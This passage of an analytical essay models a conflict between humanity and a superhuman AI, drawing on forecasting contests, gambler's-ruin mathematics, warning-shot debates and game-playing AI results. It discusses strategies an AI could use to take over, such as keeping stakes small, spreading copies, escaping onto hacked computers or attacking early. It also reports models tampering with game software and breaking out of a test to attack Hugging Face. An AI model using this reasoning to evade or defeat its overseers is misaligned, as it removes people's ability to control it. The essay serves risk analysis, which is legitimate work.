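Sokota and colleagues explain that competent Stratego players beat top players more often than they would in chess, partly because strong play requires so much randomness. A bluff that is right on average sometimes fails, and an attack on an unknown piece may be a disaster. This luck comes from the players' own choices, but it narrows the gap in results between stronger and weaker players just as dice would.

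Hidden information also gives an advantage to players who are better at working out what the opponent holds and at making the opponent guess wrongly. In all the matches above, this advantage was enough to keep the stronger side ahead. Barrage Stratego, a short version with eight pieces a side, has more bluffing and less predictable results than the full game, but Ataraxos still won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports superhuman play in Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only the squares their own pieces can reach.

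These results suggest that hidden information makes an upset more likely in a single game without changing which side is the favourite. But in all of these games, both sides hide similar information under rules they both know. In a conflict between people and an AI, the two sides might have very different information. An AI trained on most of what people have written would have a great deal of information about how they behave. But its developers could inspect its internal workings, read its messages and run it in invented situations, and the AI could not reliably tell which situations were real.

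Ataraxos also learned to guess hidden pieces through an enormous number of simulated games in which it could check its guesses. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to work on strategic problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Nobody has one for a war or a political crisis, and an AI with a poor model of its opponents could make confident mistakes. This is probably the best reason to think secrecy would help the weaker side more in a real conflict than it does in Stratego, but it becomes a weaker reason as AIs get better at modelling people.

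### How far ahead can anyone see?

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) make a more ambitious argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They argue that many real systems are so chaotic that planners can't know most of what they need to, and extra skill brings little benefit over long periods. An AI might be far better than people at well-defined tasks with quick results, such as writing a program or finding a flaw in one, without being much better at steering a country for ten years. People could then use AI tools for the short tasks and still compete with AI in long-term strategy.

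Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts illustrates chaos with pinball in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). Because the ball bounces off round obstacles, a small error about its position grows with every bounce. If each bounce multiplies the error by five, then after n bounces:

error = starting error × 5^n

Suppose someone knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about a ten-millionth of a millimetre. After 12 bounces the error is 24 millimetres, nearly the width of the ball, and the forecast is useless. With a starting error 10,000 times as large, the forecast would last about six bounces, so the far more precise measurement adds only about six more. If world events behave like this, even an enormous advantage in intelligence would let an AI predict only a little further ahead.

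Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a testable prediction from a similar idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they argue for treating AI as a powerful but ordinary technology. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they write that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can remove, and that people are already close to that limit. They therefore expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly humans who work in teams with simple tools.

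### What the forecasting contests show

Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly better than AI. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, still beat every AI model on a test called ForecastBench. They noted that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

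Cowen was closer. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes a scale on which someone who answers 50% to every question scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Ordinary people average 62.8, the best AI systems 68.8 and superforecasters 68.9. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

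The forecasting site Metaculus avoids that problem by giving the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to a team of the ten best bots. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest score at −0.26, far too close to zero to show which side was better. Four of the ten professionals each still did better than every bot.

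The spring contest also shows how much the result depends on the scoring method. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, which would make them 100-point favourites if each question counted as a game. But the bots often won by larger margins, so the average scores were almost level.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far on ordinary questions, where AI has matched the best people but not clearly passed them. But the results at this point would look the same whether AI had reached a permanent limit or was just passing the human level as it improved. According to Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, we should have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

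The trend so far gives some reason to doubt that people are at the limit of prediction. Much of what they treat as chance may be information that nobody had time to look up. De Neufville had thought a year earlier that AI could not compete with top forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) attributes the change since then largely to AI's speed and thoroughness. In half an hour an AI can do research that would take de Neufville a week, and one bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question.

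Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters at about 70%. Based on the size of earlier advances in forecasting and chess, it roughly estimates that the best possible AI would give an average probability of 54% to 62% to events that happened and that a good prediction market had rated at 50%.

That is a larger advantage than it seems. Suppose a forecaster answers either 75% or 25% to every such question and is well calibrated, so that events it rates at 75% happen three times in four. Among the events that happen, it will have rated three quarters at 75% and one quarter at 25%, an average of 62.5%. Yet it would win three out of four bets at even money. By the same reasoning, an average of 54% means winning about 64% of such bets. In rating terms, the best possible forecaster would be roughly 100 to 190 points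 ahead of the market, a far smaller lead than Stockfish has over an amateur.

Predictability also depends on the subject. Astral Codex Ten points out that sports leagues work hard to make matches even, so that nobody can be sure of the result. Many questions in geopolitics are far easier to answer, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. Nobody arranges a conflict to be even, so its result may be easier to predict than that of a football match between two good teams.

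### Steering without seeing ahead

Forecasting contests test how well people predict events they cannot influence. A side in a conflict is trying to bring about an outcome, which can be much easier than predicting one. For example, a pinball player cannot predict the ball's twelfth bounce, but can catch the ball on a flipper and aim again.

In the pinball example, controlling the ball takes much less precision than predicting its path. If a player measured the ball's position after every bounce and corrected it to within one millimetre, the error would grow to five millimetres by the next bounce and then be corrected again, so it would never exceed five millimetres, however long the game lasted. An ordinary ruler is precise enough for this, whereas a forecast made with atomic precision fails after 12 bounces. Similarly, controlling the weather a year from now might take less effort than predicting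 it.

Steering like this requires frequent observation, fast reactions and enough force to make corrections. An AI would probably have the first two, but its force would depend on its resources, so a large human head start would still matter. People who saw an AI steering events towards an outcome they disliked could also steer the other way, and the disturbances it had to correct would then come from opponents trying to make its task harder.

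Choosing the right push also requires forecasting what will happen if one acts in a certain way. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's experts think the systems have improved but remain behind top superforecasters. The institute is now testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. AI currently appears to be weaker at the kind of forecasting that matters most for steering, though nobody has shown that this is a lasting limit.

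Chaos is also a better defence against long plans than against short ones. A scheme to shape a country's politics over ten years would have to survive thousands of unforeseen events, but an attack on a computer network might be over in an hour. An AI could also avoid relying on a long chain of predictions by gathering money, computers and allies that would be useful in almost any future, and changing its plans as events unfolded. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore applies least to an AI that wins through a series of short tasks that it does better than people. They would reply that people can use AI tools for short tasks too, but this helps only if those tools are nearly as good and do what people ask.

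Unpredictability also makes human defence harder. Alexander notes that human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and an AI solved one within months. If people can't predict what an AI will be able to do, they may not know which precautions they need until it is too late to take them.

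## Repeated contests and accumulating stakes

When a coin flip settles three games in four, an 800-point favourite is expected to score only 62% in a single game. If the two sides meet repeatedly, the result depends on how each round affects the next, and the same 62% can lead to almost certain victory or almost certain failure.

### Winning most of the rounds

Suppose first that whoever wins more rounds wins overall. A side that wins each round with probability 0.62 wins 68% of best-of-three series, 80% of best-of-11 and about 99% of best-of-101. It would need a lead of about 850 rating points to win a single game 99% of the time, so a long series restores all of the advantage that the coin flips removed.

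Luck matters less in a long series because good and bad luck largely cancel. The favourite wins about 63 of 101 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. It loses the series only if it wins 50 or fewer, which is two and a half standard deviations below that average. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the effect of luck grows only with its square root.

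Backgammon ratings allow for this, because dice decide much of a single game and players usually play a match to a set number of points. FIBS, an early internet backgammon server, used this formula, where n is the number of points needed to win the match:

underdog's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(D√n/2000))

On this scale, a 400-point favourite wins 61% of one-point matches and 91% of 25-point matches. The formula for 25-point matches is the same as for chess, and in shorter matches the same rating gap gives the favourite a lower chance of winning.

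The square root is reasonable, but the 2000 is a convention, and players were asking in 1994 whether the formula had any basis. If every game were worth one point, a player who won 61% of games would win 95% of 25-point matches, not the 91% the formula gives. A backgammon game can be worth several points, so a match contains fewer games than its length suggests, which may explain the difference. These formulas are still changing. The site Backgammon Galaxy recently revised its model of expected wins and fixed a bug that affected players rated within 100 points of each other.

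The 99% figure depends on luck being independent from round to round. Suppose instead that an AI is either strong enough to win every round or too weak to win any, and an observer thinks it 62% likely to be strong enough. The observer should then give it a 62% chance of winning a series of any length. A longer series averages out luck, but it doesn't help the observer predict in advance which side is stronger, which is a large part of the uncertainty about a superhuman AI.

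### When winnings carry over

In a series, each round starts afresh. In the gambler's ruin problem, the loser of each round pays the winner one unit, and play goes on until one side has nothing left. *Notes on the Gamber's Ruin Problem* (2018) sets it out for two players with separate stakes. Let the stronger side start with i units out of a total of N, and let it win each round with probability p and lose with probability q. Its chance of taking everything, P(i), depends on what happens in the next round:

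P(i) = p × P(i+1) + q × P(i−1)

P(0) is 0 and P(N) is 1. Because p and q add up to 1, the equation rearranges to:

P(i+1) − P(i) = (q/p) × (P(i) − P(i−1))

Each extra unit therefore raises the chance of winning by q/p times as much as the unit before it. Call this ratio r. Under the logistic model, r = 10^(−D/400). The N increases form a geometric series that must add up to 1, and adding up the first i of them gives the formula in lecture notes by Sigman (2009):

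P(i) = (1 − r^i) / (1 − r^N)

If the sides are equally strong, the chance is simply i/N.

| Starting units, out of 100 | No gap | 20-point gap | 100-point gap | 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% | 44% | 90% |
| 5 | 5% | 44% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 68% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

With a 400-point rating advantage, a side that starts with one unit against 99 wins everything nine times in ten. It would do just as well against an opponent with a million units. Its chance of ruin is 10%, almost all of it from the first round, which it loses 9% of the time. If it starts with two units, its chance of ruin is 1%.

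This is very different from a material handicap in chess, where a missing queen counts against the stronger player for the whole game. Here the stronger side uses its skill anew in every round, and everything it wins makes it harder to eliminate. If both sides start with m units, the formula simplifies to:

chance of taking everything = 1 / (1 + 10^(−mD/400))

When two sides start with m units each and the loser of each round gives the winner one unit, each side's chance of taking everything follows the chess formula with the rating gap multiplied by m. With ten units each, a side that wins 62% of rounds takes everything 99% of the time, and the contest lasts about 41 rounds on average.

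### Who sets the stakes?

The weaker side does badly in these examples because it risks only one unit at a time, so its opponent's advantage accumulates over many rounds. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who can choose how much to stake. When the odds are unfavourable, the best strategy is bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. *Two new models for the two-person red-and-black game* explains that a shorter game seems to give such a gambler a better chance.

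Suppose an AI has a 100-point advantage and starts with one unit out of 100. If each round is played for one unit, it has a 44% chance of taking everything. If people could set the stakes and played boldly, they would stake as much as the AI had each time, and it would have to win six rounds in a row just to reach 64 units. Its chance would fall to about 6%. With a 400-point advantage, the same change in stakes would lower its chance from 90% to 56%.

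In a real conflict both sides influence the stakes. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* analyses games in which both players choose their stakes and the stakes affect who wins. In equilibrium the disadvantaged player bets boldly and the favoured player bets timidly. An AI that expected to win most encounters would therefore have reason to keep each one small. People would have reason to treat an early, minor encounter as decisive, while the AI still had little to lose.

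### Plans with many steps

A plan can also fail if any one step fails. If it has k independent steps that each succeed with probability E, the whole plan works with probability E^k. A 20-step plan works only 15% of the time at a 400-point advantage and 82% of the time at 800 points. If each step succeeds 62% of the time, the plan works about once in 14,000 attempts.

With a 400-point rating advantage at each step, a plan's chance of success falls to one half after about seven steps. With an 800-point advantage, it falls to one half after about 70. Each additional 400 points therefore allows a plan about ten times as long. An AI that had to earn money, hire people, gain access to a laboratory and develop a weapon in secret would need either a very large advantage at each step or a short plan.

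Allowing one retry per step would also help. It would raise the success rate of a 20-step plan at 400 points to 85%, slightly above the rate for the same plan at 800 points without retries. Retries help only if the failures don't expose the plan. The steps also may not be independent. If they all depended on whether the AI understood its opponents correctly, it might succeed at all of them or none, and the chance for the whole plan could be as high as 91%.

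The same arithmetic can work against defenders. If people have a 99% chance of stopping each attack, and the attacker needs only one success, it has about an even chance of succeeding within 70 attacks.

### Elimination by accident

Some dangers end a contest no matter how well a side plays. If a side has a 2% chance of being eliminated by accident in each round, its chance of surviving 50 rounds is 0.98^50, or 36%.

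Slow growth is dangerous for an AI because each round brings another chance of an accident. An AI with a 400-point advantage that starts with one unit needs about 120 rounds to win the other 99. A 2% risk in each round of an accident that destroys it would cut its chance of taking everything from 90% to about 8%. Larger stakes would shorten the contest but increase the risk of losing it. An AI could reduce the risk of accident by running copies in many places. People are already spread around the world, so an accident would have to be much larger to eliminate all of them than to destroy an AI on a few servers.

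### War as a sequence of battles

Political scientists have used similar mathematics to model war. *Fighting Battles, Winning Wars* (Smith, 1998) treats a war as a random walk in which each battle moves one country closer to victory and the other closer to defeat. Most earlier models treated a war as a single lottery. In Smith's model, a country wins by gradually reducing its opponent's capacity to resist, and the losing side often surrenders before its final defeat.

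*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models war almost exactly as the gambler's ruin problem. Two countries fight over N military objectives, one battle at a time. The winner of each battle gains one objective, and a country that loses them all must accept whatever terms the other imposes. A country can also improve its position without becoming better at fighting. Slantchev gives the example of Czechoslovakia surrendering the Sudetenland and its fortifications to Germany in 1938. In the ruin formula, this raised Germany's i while p stayed the same.

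But the chance of winning a battle can change during a war, and it is hard to say in which direction. Slantchev points out that defeat at Dunkirk in May 1940 strengthened Britain's will to fight, while defeat in June did not do the same for France.

A defeat also gives the losing side information. In Slantchev's model, one country doesn't know how strong its opponent is, and learns from the battles and from how the opponent negotiates. If people initially think an AI is equally likely to be their equal or 400 points stronger, then after five straight defeats they should be 95% sure that it is stronger. But an AI that began with one unit would have six by then, and if it was 400 points stronger, its chance of ruin would be one in a million.

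If people could also learn to fight better, the outcome would depend heavily on how quickly they learned. Suppose the AI starts with one unit out of 100 and a 400-point advantage, which people eventually eliminate. The AI's chance of taking everything is about 8% if this takes ten rounds, but 75% if it takes 100, because the AI already holds most of the units when the sides become equal. The AI could also learn during the contest, which would make it harder for people to catch up.

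Most wars end in a settlement before either side has lost everything, and Slantchev notes that countries tend to recover from war fairly quickly. Defeat in war is therefore often less final than the gambler's ruin.

### Does humanity get only one try?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that defeat by a superintelligence would be final. He says people must succeed the first time they build an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to try again if they failed.

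Yudkowsky compares this to France in 1940. The French had built the Maginot Line, an expensive system of border forts, and left gaps where they thought the terrain would slow an invader. They expected a German army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give French troops time to get into position. The Germans crossed quickly enough to defeat them. French soldiers fought many battles, but France could not go back to 1929 and build the line differently. A contest can allow only one attempt overall, even if its participants survive many small failures along the way.

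France recovered its independence because its allies kept fighting. Humanity would have no such ally if it lost to an AI, so its defeat would probably be more final than France's.

Yudkowsky gives another example of why practice might not be enough. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that leaked and built up during 11 months in zero gravity, which engineers could not reproduce on Earth. Similarly, people can safely experiment only on AIs too weak to kill everyone. An AI that became strong enough might behave differently for that reason, just as someone who can be trusted with ten dollars might steal a billion.

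Plans to correct mistakes later can fail too. NASA designed the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates from Earth, and in 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. After that the lander could receive no more updates.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a try more precisely. In one version, the first critical try comes when a single AI first has a decisive strategic advantage. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AI chooses to do. People may not know when that moment has come, and getting through it would not end the danger, because they might later build an even more powerful AI. But they can learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe, and they have sometimes succeeded at difficult things the first time, such as landing on the moon.

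A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes the same danger as a chance of catastrophe at each of a limited number of AI capability levels. If the chance of catastrophe were 2% at each of 50 levels, humanity would have a 36% chance of surviving them all, as in the accident example. If work on weaker AIs halved the chance of catastrophe at each new level, humanity would have a 96% chance of surviving, however many levels there were. If the chance of catastrophe instead rose as AIs became more capable, humanity's chance of surviving would be below 36%.

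Yudkowsky doesn't deny that people can learn from weaker AIs. The disagreement is about whether people can learn enough, and several commenters pointed out that historical examples can't settle this. The loss of the Mars Observer shows that careful preparation can fail, but not how often it would fail with AI.

### The AI's first try

An AI that attacked would also be doing something new. In a discussion of nuclear war that Rodriguez summarises, two guests argue that a country can't test a first strike on its real target, so even with AI it would be extremely hard to be nearly certain of success. An AI planning to take over the world would face the same problem, so Yudkowsky's argument about untested projects applies to both sides, although a superintelligence might need less practice than people do.

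titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argues that an overconfident AI would probably attack too early, fail, and alert everyone. The name comes from a video game player who rushed into battle before the rest of the team was ready. An AI that waited might be replaced, discovered or overtaken by a rival, so it would have to estimate when it was ready, and the AI with the most optimistic estimate would attack first.

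In titotal's first simulation, 1,000 hostile AIs each need ten years to prepare. Their estimates of that time average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, and never close to ten. With ten AIs, it most often comes after about 7.5 years. With three, all of them wait long enough about one time in eight.

In another simulation, developers release AIs over five years, and the later ones need less preparation and judge more accurately how much they need. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years, and is 7.6 years too early. titotal stresses that the numbers are only illustrative.

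The result depends on the AIs making different mistakes. If similar training gave them all the same error, a thousand AIs would behave more like one, and there might be no early attack. An AI might also wait longer because it realises that the first attacker is likely to be overconfident. And titotal accepts that the argument would fail if an AI went from harmless to unstoppable very quickly.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that a warning would have to come from a weaker AI. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They doubt that people would respond to a weaker AI's failure by stopping work on stronger ones. NASA learned from the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew because its engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause.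 AI developers can't trace an AI's behaviour in the same detail, so they might simply train the AI until the problem became rare.

There are historical precedents for both a strong and a weak response. titotal points to the September 11 attacks, which changed airport security for decades, and to Chernobyl, which helped to slow the growth of nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares point to COVID-19. Research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely without restriction, even though a laboratory leak was a possible cause of the pandemic.

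*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists eight conditions for a warning to bring effective action, including that it comes early enough, that people blame AI for it, and that a suitable policy is ready. Relying on such a warning is another plan in which every step must succeed. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all eight would be only 17%. An AI-assisted pandemic might fail as a warning because it might be hard to trace to AI, and it might lead governments to use more AI to prevent the next one.

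A simple model shows how much depends on the response. Let s be the chance that an AI's attempt to take over succeeds, and a the chance that a failed attempt makes people prevent all later ones. If attempts otherwise continue, then:

chance that an AI eventually succeeds = s / (s + a − sa)

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success (s). An AI eventually succeeds 18% of the time if each failure has a 50% chance of leading people to prevent further attempts (a), and 69% of the time if that chance is 5%. The real risk would be higher if later AIs were more capable than the ones that failed. Even when most attempts would fail, people are safe only if they respond well to the failures.

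An incident in July 2026 was a limited test of how people respond. Models that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). They took tens of thousands of automated actions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). They were after information about the test, not control of the world, and the immediate damage was limited. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

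One early response was to build more defensive tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security technology for AI, though Platformer considers it mostly a lobbying effort. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* expects a similar response after a cyberattack, with people alarmed about AI using more of it for defence. Public alarm grew again in late August, when Platformer described a 91-page report by outside researchers on how the AI agents had coordinated the attack.

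Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* raises the possibility that OpenAI disclosed the attack only because the police were already investigating, and that similar incidents have gone unreported. A failed attempt that stays secret doesn't alert anyone, so the next AI can try again.

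## Open rules and actions outside the game

The formulas so far all assume a fixed set of moves. Open rules, which also allow actions outside the game, favour the weaker player against a program like Stockfish. A person who has lost a thousand games to Stockfish can still switch it off, but Stockfish can't edit the board, bribe the arbiter or switch off its opponent.

A more general AI could also act outside the game. Language models told to win a game have occasionally tampered with its software instead, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the test they were taking.

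### More plans to choose from

In an online discussion of queen-handicap chess, one participant suggested that safeguards on an AI could work like the extra queen. Tools for reading its internal workings and checks on its behaviour might let people reliably beat a rogue superintelligence. Another replied that Stockfish can't rewrite the position in a text file, or punch its opponent and take their wallet, but a superintelligence in a losing position might do something equivalent. On this view, results from narrow programs in bounded games set only a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do. The first participant still thought people had a chance if they could keep the contest unbalanced in their favour, but agreed that their advantage would shrink if an AI escaped and ran itself on millions of hacked computers.

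Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of such a move in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the AI in their story considers many routes to power, then releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers. People turn to the AI for cures, which gives it the power it sought. The story illustrates such a plan but is not evidence that it would work. According to Lawfare's review, the book also argues that training an AI to succeed amounts to training it to want things, much as a successful chess program protects its queen. An AI trained only on whether it succeeded would have no particular reason to prefer moves inside the game.

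A simple model shows how a larger set of options could help the stronger side. Suppose there are N possible plans, of which people can examine 100 and an AI can examine all. The side with the better plan wins, and if both find the best plan they score half a point each. People find the best plan with probability 100/N, so:

AI's expected score = 1 − 50/N

| Possible plans | AI's expected score | Equivalent rating gap |
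|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 512 |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 920 |
| 100,000 | 99.95% | 1,320 |

Both sides' abilities are the same in every row. With only 100 plans, the AI's extra capacity is useless, as it would be in noughts and crosses. Jones's results for Hex, where larger boards allowed larger rating gaps, fit the same pattern. If the real world offers far more plans than a chessboard does, a gap measured at chess could understate a general AI's advantage.

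But the model assumes that the AI can tell which plan is best. Suppose instead that the quality of plans follows a bell curve and the AI can only estimate it. If ρ is the correlation between its estimates and the truth, then picking the plan that looks best gives, on average:

quality of the chosen plan = ρ × quality of the best plan examined

The best of 100 plans is typically 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above. An AI that examines 10,000 plans with a ρ of 0.5 would typically choose one 1.9 standard deviations above average, which is worse than what people would choose from 100 if they judged plans perfectly. Searching a hundred times as many plans gives the AI an advantage only if its ρ is at least 65% of people's.

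### Where good judgement comes from

After AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a workshop at the Chinese Academy of Military Science concluded that an AI could devise better tactics and stratagems than a human player, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Go Spotting* (2019). AlphaGo's successors learned to judge a Go position by playing millions of games against themselves. Each game used very few resources and ended with an exact score, but an AI can't practice real war under these conditions.

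The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make this objection in detail. Their *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) argues that AI makes predictions easy to produce, but that predictions are useful only with good data and clear judgement, and both may be missing in war. By judgement they mean deciding how much each outcome is worth. Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military tasks by these two requirements. Logistics and administration have plentiful data and clear goals, so they suit automation. Strategy and command have neither, so people should keep the advantage there. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that AI needs many chances to train, while war is rare and unpredictable.

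They also argue that if an AI becomes good at solving a certain problem, an intelligent enemy will try to change the problem. Lindsay grants that a swarm of AI-controlled drones might quickly defeat a modern company of soldiers, but doubts that the company would still be fighting the same way by the time such swarms existed.

Both authors were writing about armies that use AI as a tool. Half of the argument doesn't carry over to an AI fighting for itself, because such an AI would already have its own aims and nobody would need to tell it which outcomes were worth having. The shortage of data would remain, which means a low ρ in the model above. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasts but not to end strategic surprise, partly because opponents can corrupt the data it relies on.

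How much this protects people depends on the AI's plan. An AI can't practise a world war, but some of its other options closely resemble games. For example, it can practise breaking into computers thousands of times on copies of the same software, and each attempt clearly succeeds or fails.

### StarCraft II and Dota 2

In 2018 and 2019, two AI programs played professionals at video games much messier than chess. The results are old, but they show what happened to self-taught skill as the number of options grew.

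In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar won ten private games of StarCraft II against two professionals. It could see the whole map at once, apart from areas hidden from both players' view, while the professionals had to move a camera around. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found another advantage in the recordings. In every win over Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), the stronger of the two, AlphaStar gave about 500 or more commands a minute during its fastest five seconds of combat. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar probably won through speed, though this is hard to establish.

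In January 2019 MaNa played a live game against a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera and had trained for half as long as the earlier version. MaNa won by exploiting a flaw in how it managed its units.

DeepMind then limited the program to 22 actions every five seconds, kept the camera view and entered it anonymously in online games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it ranked above 99.8% of rated players. Opponents didn't know they were playing the program, so they couldn't study it, and the paper acknowledges that the test did not directly measure whether repeated play would expose weaknesses. MaNa, quoted in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), could still spot some weaknesses.

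AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible actions at each step, which made good strategies hard to find by trial and error. A program that had learned to fight with ground units would do worse at first if it tried building aircraft, and random exploration was very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct actions needed to use aircraft well. DeepMind therefore started by training the program on recordings of human games, which alone brought it above 84% of players. It also penalised the program for straying too far from human play. Having more options gave AlphaStar more strategies to discover, but it needed human examples to find them. Today's language models have a similar starting point for many real activities, since they have learned from much of what people have written.

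OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between teams of five in which each player controls one hero. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the matches used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units, and that the program bought items according to hand-written rules.

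The limit on heroes greatly reduced the number of possible drafts, in which the teams take turns choosing heroes before play. Irpan (2019) calculates that 17 heroes allow 9,801,792 pairs of teams, few enough for a computer to evaluate every one. The same calculation for all 117 heroes gives about 45 quadrillion pairs, more than four billion times as many. OpenAI tried to expand the roster to 25, but the program didn't learn the new heroes quickly enough to reach professional level before the match. OpenAI (2019) puts the program's total practice at about 45,000 years of play and acknowledges that collecting so much experience can be impractical outside a simulation.

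The game's publisher also kept revising the rules during training. OpenAI moved the program to a new version of the game eight days before the program played the champions. At its average pace, it could play about 2,000 years of games in that time. A program with this much practice can cope with new rules, provided someone gives it a simulator that includes them.

After the match, OpenAI let anyone play against the program for four days. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and without those it won 99.0%, equivalent to a rating gap of about 800 points. But GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, which corresponds to a gap of only about 200 points. Counting only teams that had won exaggerates their strength, but luck probably doesn't explain all their wins. ONE Esports reports that one team won ten games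 in a row. A team with a 24% chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in 1.6 million attempts.

That team kept attacking buildings in separate parts of the map, a strategy known as split-pushing, which let it avoid the large group battles OpenAI Five relied on heavily. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that the program had stopped learning before the event, so anything that worked once could work again. The team did not need to outfight the program because, like the Go attackers with their ring trap, it found another way to win within the rules.

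### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

Air combat is a real military task, but a dogfight can be almost as bounded as a video game. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a competition for AI pilots in simulated F-16 fighters armed only with guns. The winner, built by Heron Systems, had the equivalent of about 12 years of flying experience. It then beat a human F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, 5–0.

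Five games are weak evidence of a large gap, since an AI only as good as its opponent would win all five about once in 32 matches. The way the AI won is more informative, because it illustrates that changing the problem does not help against an opponent who is also better at the new one. In one fight, Banger dived to draw the AI close to the ground, where it couldn't point its gun low enough to fire. According to The Next Web (2020), this seemed to work for a few seconds, but then the AI got back behind Banger and won.

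The simulation gave the AI exact information about both aircraft, which never happens in real combat (Aviation Today, 2020). The AI may also have learned to exploit some quirk of the simulator. DARPA's next step was to test such programs on actual aircraft (DefenceTalk). In September 2023, an AI flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA said the safety pilots on board never had to take over, but it did not say who won.

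In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an AI from the company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter on three test flights. The flights involved mock combat beyond visual range, where sensors and deception matter more than tight turns, and on the last one the opponent was a real Gripen D. Saab announced a success but gave no tally of wins. The public record shows that AI can fly a fighter in mock combat, but it doesn't include the results needed to estimate a rating gap outside simulation.

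Even a large gap in dogfighting skill would cover only a small part of an air war. A side with worse pilots could bomb the other side's runways, make it run out of fuel or shoot at its planes from the ground.

### Language models in simulated crises

Simulated crises give an AI more freedom than a dogfight does, because a player can negotiate, threaten, build up forces or attack. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight invented countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

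The experiment measured how readily the models escalated, not how well they would do against people, and those models are now several generations old. It would also be hard to say who had won. The rules of the board game Diplomacy define a winner, but in a crisis, whether a country that gains territory and loses two cities has done well depends on what it wanted. This is what Goldfarb and Lindsay mean by difficult judgement. Without a reliable score, such exercises are poor tests of a program and poor training for it.

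### Millennium Challenge 2002

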